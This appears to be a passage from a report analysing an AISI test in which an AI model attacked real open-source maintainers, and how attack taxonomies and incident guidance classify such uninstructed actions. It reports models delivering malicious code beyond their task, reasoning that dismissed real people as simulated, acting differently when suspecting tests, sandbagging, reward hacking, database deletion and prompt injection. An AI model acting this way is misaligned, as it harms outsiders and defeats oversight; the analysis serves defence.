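Timing also seemed to matter in Anthropic's own replays. When replayed from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% after staff edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when shown that the developers were real. AISI's replays started just before the malicious change, which may be why facts made so little difference there.

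Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although the date was correct. It also argued that a proper exercise would never depend on attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing tasks over judging evidence correctly, but they could not check this without details of the training. Their analysis also relies on the model's own words, which may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

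Other models behave similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight of them on 100 simulated hacking challenges, running each challenge several times for most models, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
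| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that scored 0% probably deserve different levels of trust. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm. Even so, zero attempts in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, assuming the runs are independent.

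The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because their outputs raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than those of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's outputs described its tool results as fake in 89% of runs, so it might act differently on a real network, although its attacks were outside the task's scope either way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

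### Filing the July test

Each of the main taxonomies has an entry for part of what happened, but most of these entries describe the danger to other people's systems rather than the fault in the agent.

| Taxonomy | Best fit | What fails or misleads |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Phishing; indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) against other people's coding tools | The record makes Mythos 5 "the adversary" and has no place for the organisation that was running it |
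| NIST AML taxonomy, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), for the same coding tools | "Misaligned outputs" (.027) sounds right but covers attacks through planted text |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | Excessive agency (3) | "Supply chain" (4) describes the maintainers' risk, not AISI's |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Rogue agents (ASI10); tool misuse (ASI02) | "Agent goal hijack" (ASI01) implies an attacker who did not exist |

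ATLAS would serve the maintainers quite well, because they could respond to the deceptive emails, malicious change and hidden instructions they received in the same way whether these came from a criminal or a runaway test. It would help AISI much less. An AISI analyst looking for the adversary's way in would find none, because AISI had started the agent itself.

NIST's misuse category does not fit either, because it requires someone to get round restrictions deliberately, and AISI had permission to switch the filters off. Without an attacker or misuse, nothing about Mythos 5 itself can be recorded under the 2025 index.

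OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection covers any input with effects the developer did not intend, even without an attacker. Read literally, it would make the testers' mistaken instruction a prompt injection and, oddly, put the July test in the same category as EchoLeak.

Excessive agency is the most useful label because it points to the open internet connection, which AISI could change. But it leaves out a large difference between models that permissions alone do not explain. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had internet access and no cyber filters, did so in one of 35 (3%).

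### OWASP's entries for misaligned agents

OWASP's February 2025 guide to agent threats lists "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" and "rogue agents" separately. The Top 10 published that December combines them in one entry, ASI10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the "Replit meltdown", in which a coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Their example of goal hijack, ASI01, is an attack in which "hidden prompts" turned assistants into tools for stealing data.

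These descriptions separate actions caused by an attacker redirecting the agent (ASI01) from actions that come from the agent itself (ASI10). But the ASI10 description includes both misalignment, which is a cause, and concealment, which is a behavior that hijacked agents can also show. In EchoLeak, which OWASP uses to illustrate hijacking, the planted email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. An analyst who treats concealment as a sign of a rogue agent would therefore misclassify EchoLeak.

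The entry also covers agents that someone has compromised, so the code ASI10 does not show whether there was an attacker. The older guide's separate heading for misaligned behaviour was better in this respect, though "deceptive" in its name raises the same difficulty as "concealment".

A company's accounts agent might send customer records to an unknown address because an attacker planted an email instructing it to, or because it found an outside service that would finish its task faster. The log shows the same transfer in both cases. If the company wrongly assumes a hijack, it will search for a malicious email that does not exist, whereas wrongly assuming misalignment may lead it to complain to the model's maker and leave the email in the mailbox, where it can trigger another transfer. To tell the cases apart, the company has to keep a record of everything the agent read before it acted.

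### An incident defined by who gave the instruction

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that makes this distinction explicitly. Its central term is the "SI control incident" (SI being NIST's new name for AI). An event has to meet three conditions:

- an agent takes significant actions;
- the actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" told the agent to take them;
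- the actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the task or keeping people in charge.

Under one footnote, an action that results from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor is not a control incident, because an attacker has in effect given an instruction. Another footnote distinguishes a control incident, in which the SI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, and a control incident can also happen outside computing, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery. The guidance also defines near-misses, so that organisations can learn from events that almost became control incidents.

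The July test fits this definition better than it fits any entry in the attack taxonomies. Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack the project. AISI had not specifically forbidden it to use the internet that way or to deceive people, but the definition still applies because it includes "implicit" policies. An analyst also doesn't have to settle what the model took to be real. The maintainers, meanwhile, could record an attempted cybersecurity incident.

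Some incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration connected a test to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The testers had asked for an attack, but not on those systems. The action could be classed as uninstructed because of its targets, or as the result of an instruction that went wrong.

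The definition leaves unclear whether a misaligned agent counts as an "adversarial source", which matters when several agents are involved. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. If a misaligned agent counts, the later agents were following instructions, and only the first caused a control incident. Otherwise, all of them may have caused one. Two organisations could therefore count the same events differently.

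The guidance also sorts events only by source. It has no categories for different kinds of uninstructed action, and it leaves severity scores to future work. An organisation can use it to classify the July test as a control incident, but not to compare that test with a case where an agent books an unauthorised flight.

NIST's work on incident response has the same wide scope. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report, IR 8621, on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on SI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST plans work that includes updating SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that make, deploy and use models.

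The bulletin came out on November 2, a week before the draft SP 2400-102, whose announced focus is attacks on agents. A company that follows both may therefore use the bulletin to respond to unintended actions but find no codes for them in the draft taxonomy. That is workable if NIST connects the two, for example with a note in the taxonomy that refers readers to the incident guidance.

### Four problems beyond the July test

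Safety researchers study several problems that an attacker need not cause. Four of them show how far the existing categories stretch.

Microsoft's 2019 list of unintended failures included reward hacking. Mythos 5's behaviour in the July test resembles it, because the challenge measured success by whether the agent retrieved the data, and Mythos 5 tried to retrieve it in ways the testers did not want. Järviniemi and colleagues go further and hypothesise that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish a task. The evidence for this is indirect, but the 60% rate in the simulated challenges directly measures the behaviour.

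A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs worse than it can. A developer might then release a model with dangerous abilities that its tests had missed, or rely on poor safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other threats. The company concluded that catastrophic harm from it was "likely to be mitigated" where the sandbagging stems from misalignment that is known or arises only in certain contexts. This is the company's judgement about its own models, not a measured rate.

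A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The institute argues that control should rely less on pre-release tests and more on monitoring models in use. Asking a model directly gives a different figure from reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of AISI's simulated runs, but identified one in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

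Agents in a team might also neglect safety if each one leaves it to the others. For example, an agent that writes code may leave testing to the agent that publishes it, while the publishing agent treats the code as already tested.

In the table, "present" means that a framework has a category specifically for the problem, "partial" means that a broader category could include it, and "absent" means that no category fits. The ratings in the last column apply only to the definition of a control incident.

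| Problem | ATLAS | NIST AML taxonomy, 2025 | OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | OWASP Agentic Top 10 | NIST, NSA and CISA definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Absent | Absent | Partial: excessive agency | Partial: ASI10 | Partial: if it breaks the operator's limits |
| Deliberate underperformance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: ASI10, as concealment | Partial: if it undermines oversight |
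| Awareness of being tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Neglect of safety in teams | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: ASI08, if a fault spreads | Partial: if it leads to uninstructed action |

No cell in the table is marked "present", but some absences are more serious than others. Awareness of being tested is not a harm in itself, so a list of threats can reasonably omit it. It belongs in test reports, next to the pass rate, because it affects how far the pass rate can be trusted.

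Deliberate underperformance is the more troubling gap, because most of these categories describe something an agent does, and an underperforming agent does less than it could. It stays within its permissions and contacts nobody, so a security team watching for suspicious actions would see nothing. "Excessive agency" doesn't cover this either, because the agent is using too little of its ability. Neglect in teams is similar, since an agent that ignores a warning may break no rule, especially if nobody assigned it to check.

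### Whether attack lists should include the model

One answer is to limit lists of attacks to what attackers do. A catalogue like ATLAS is useful because attackers have aims and follow recognisable steps that defenders can look for and interrupt. The remedy for reward hacking may lie in how a company trained the model, which the security team at a hospital using it cannot change. Adding such problems to the lists would make them longer and mix work for different specialists. The EU's provisions on loss of control show that separate treatment can also be effective, since they apply to model makers without changing the list of attacks in Article 15.

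This answer works only if people read a second list. A team that plans its tests from OWASP's ten entries, or its compliance from Article 15, may never open one. People responding to an incident also have to act before they know the cause. When AISI's staff saw unusual traffic leaving a test system, they would have been wrong to let the runs continue until they knew whether the cause was an attack or misalignment.

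Another answer is to treat the model as a possible insider. Security teams already plan for employees who misuse legitimate access. They limit what each person can reach, keep records and require a second person to approve important actions. Anthropic's risk report partly takes a similar approach. It includes a threat model for misalignment in high-stakes settings, and its safeguards include monitoring the company's own use of its models, isolating them during tests and reviewing code changes. AISI concluded after the July test that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. On this view, ATLAS needs few new techniques, because the model can take the adversary's place in the existing ones.

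The comparison with employees can mislead, though. An embezzler acts against the employer, while Mythos 5 was pursuing the task AISI had set. Some measures against dishonest staff, such as the threat of dismissal or prosecution, have no obvious equivalent for a model. Every copy of a model also has the same training, and so the same faults, while employees' faults differ. If a model took a harmful uninstructed action in one of every 1,000 long tasks, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks would expect about ten incidents. A company that records every error as an insider's act may also overlook the bad instructions that contributed to it.

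The remaining answer is to classify harmful actions by consequence, whatever the cause. The maintainers received the same malicious code a criminal might have sent, and accepting it would have done the same damage. Carnegie Mellon's comments on NIST's first draft point toward this approach because they define a violation by the owner's policy, not anyone's intentions. The liability rules in the draft SAFE AI Act also point toward it. A consequence is also usually easier to establish than the reason a neural network produced it.

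But a scheme based only on consequences would record very little about the July test, since AISI found no real-world harm. It would also rate GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equally safe because neither tried to deliver malicious code, although they gave different reasons for stopping. Nor would it show what to repair. If one company lost 1,000 customer records through a planted email and another lost 1,000 through a model that took a forbidden shortcut, the two entries would be identical even though the companies need different fixes.

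These answers suit different documents. A catalogue of attack methods can reasonably cover only attackers if it tells readers where to find harm from other sources. An incident record needs to cover every source, because the person who opens it often does not know the cause. It could first describe what happened, including near-misses, and who was affected, with the source added later as operator, attacker, uninstructed or unknown. OWASP or MITRE could then count attacks without losing the other cases. The "unknown" option matters because analysts who have to choose a cause will tend to pick one that their list already has a code for.

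### Defences for both cases

Many defences work even when nobody knows why an agent misbehaved. The table sorts some common defences by whether they help against an attacker's instructions, actions that no attacker asked for, or both. Several come from the guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA.

| Defence | Agent follows an attacker | Agent acts uninstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions and allow only approved internet connections | Helps | Helps |
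| Monitor actions as they happen, with a quick way to stop the agent | Helps | Helps |
| Filter attempts to carry out cyberattacks | Helps | Helps |
| Have a person review important changes | Helps | Helps |
| Detect prompt injections and check where tools and documents came from | Helps | Little use, as there is no malicious input to find |
| State the limits of a task and check that it can be solved within them | Limited, as planted text may override the instructions | Helps |
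| Change the training that favours finishing a task by any means | Limited | Addresses a likely cause |

AISI describes the filters it switched off as mechanisms to prevent misuse, which normally means misuse by people. But a filter that detects attacks can work whether or not a person requested the attack. Anthropic says that its safeguards for Fable 5, a model on general release, would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately.

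Monitoring is less dependable when the monitor relies on the model's explanation of what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues write that in another of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have raised the right alarm, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor should therefore also compare what an agent does with an independent record of what it is allowed to do. This also helps with hijacked agents, because an attacker can supply a convincing explanation along with the instruction.

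Clear instructions deserve more attention than most lists of attacks give them. The guidance recommends telling agents the scope of a task and any restrictions on it. In the AISI replays, an explicit prohibition took almost no effort to add and prevented most of the attacks. Three in 25 still continued, so instructions alone are not reliable enough. A 12% failure rate is far too high for an agent that can reach a bank account or a hospital's records, and removing that access is safer.

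Buyers should be most careful with tools that only detect malicious input. A company could install an excellent prompt-injection filter, pass every test for OWASP's top-ranked risk and still have no protection against harmful actions by an agent that, like Mythos 5, received no malicious prompt.

Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. This containment protects outsiders, but it does not make a model less likely to attack when another organisation connects it to the internet. Testers still have to find out how the model behaves, and simulations are a safe way to do that only as long as the model treats them as real.
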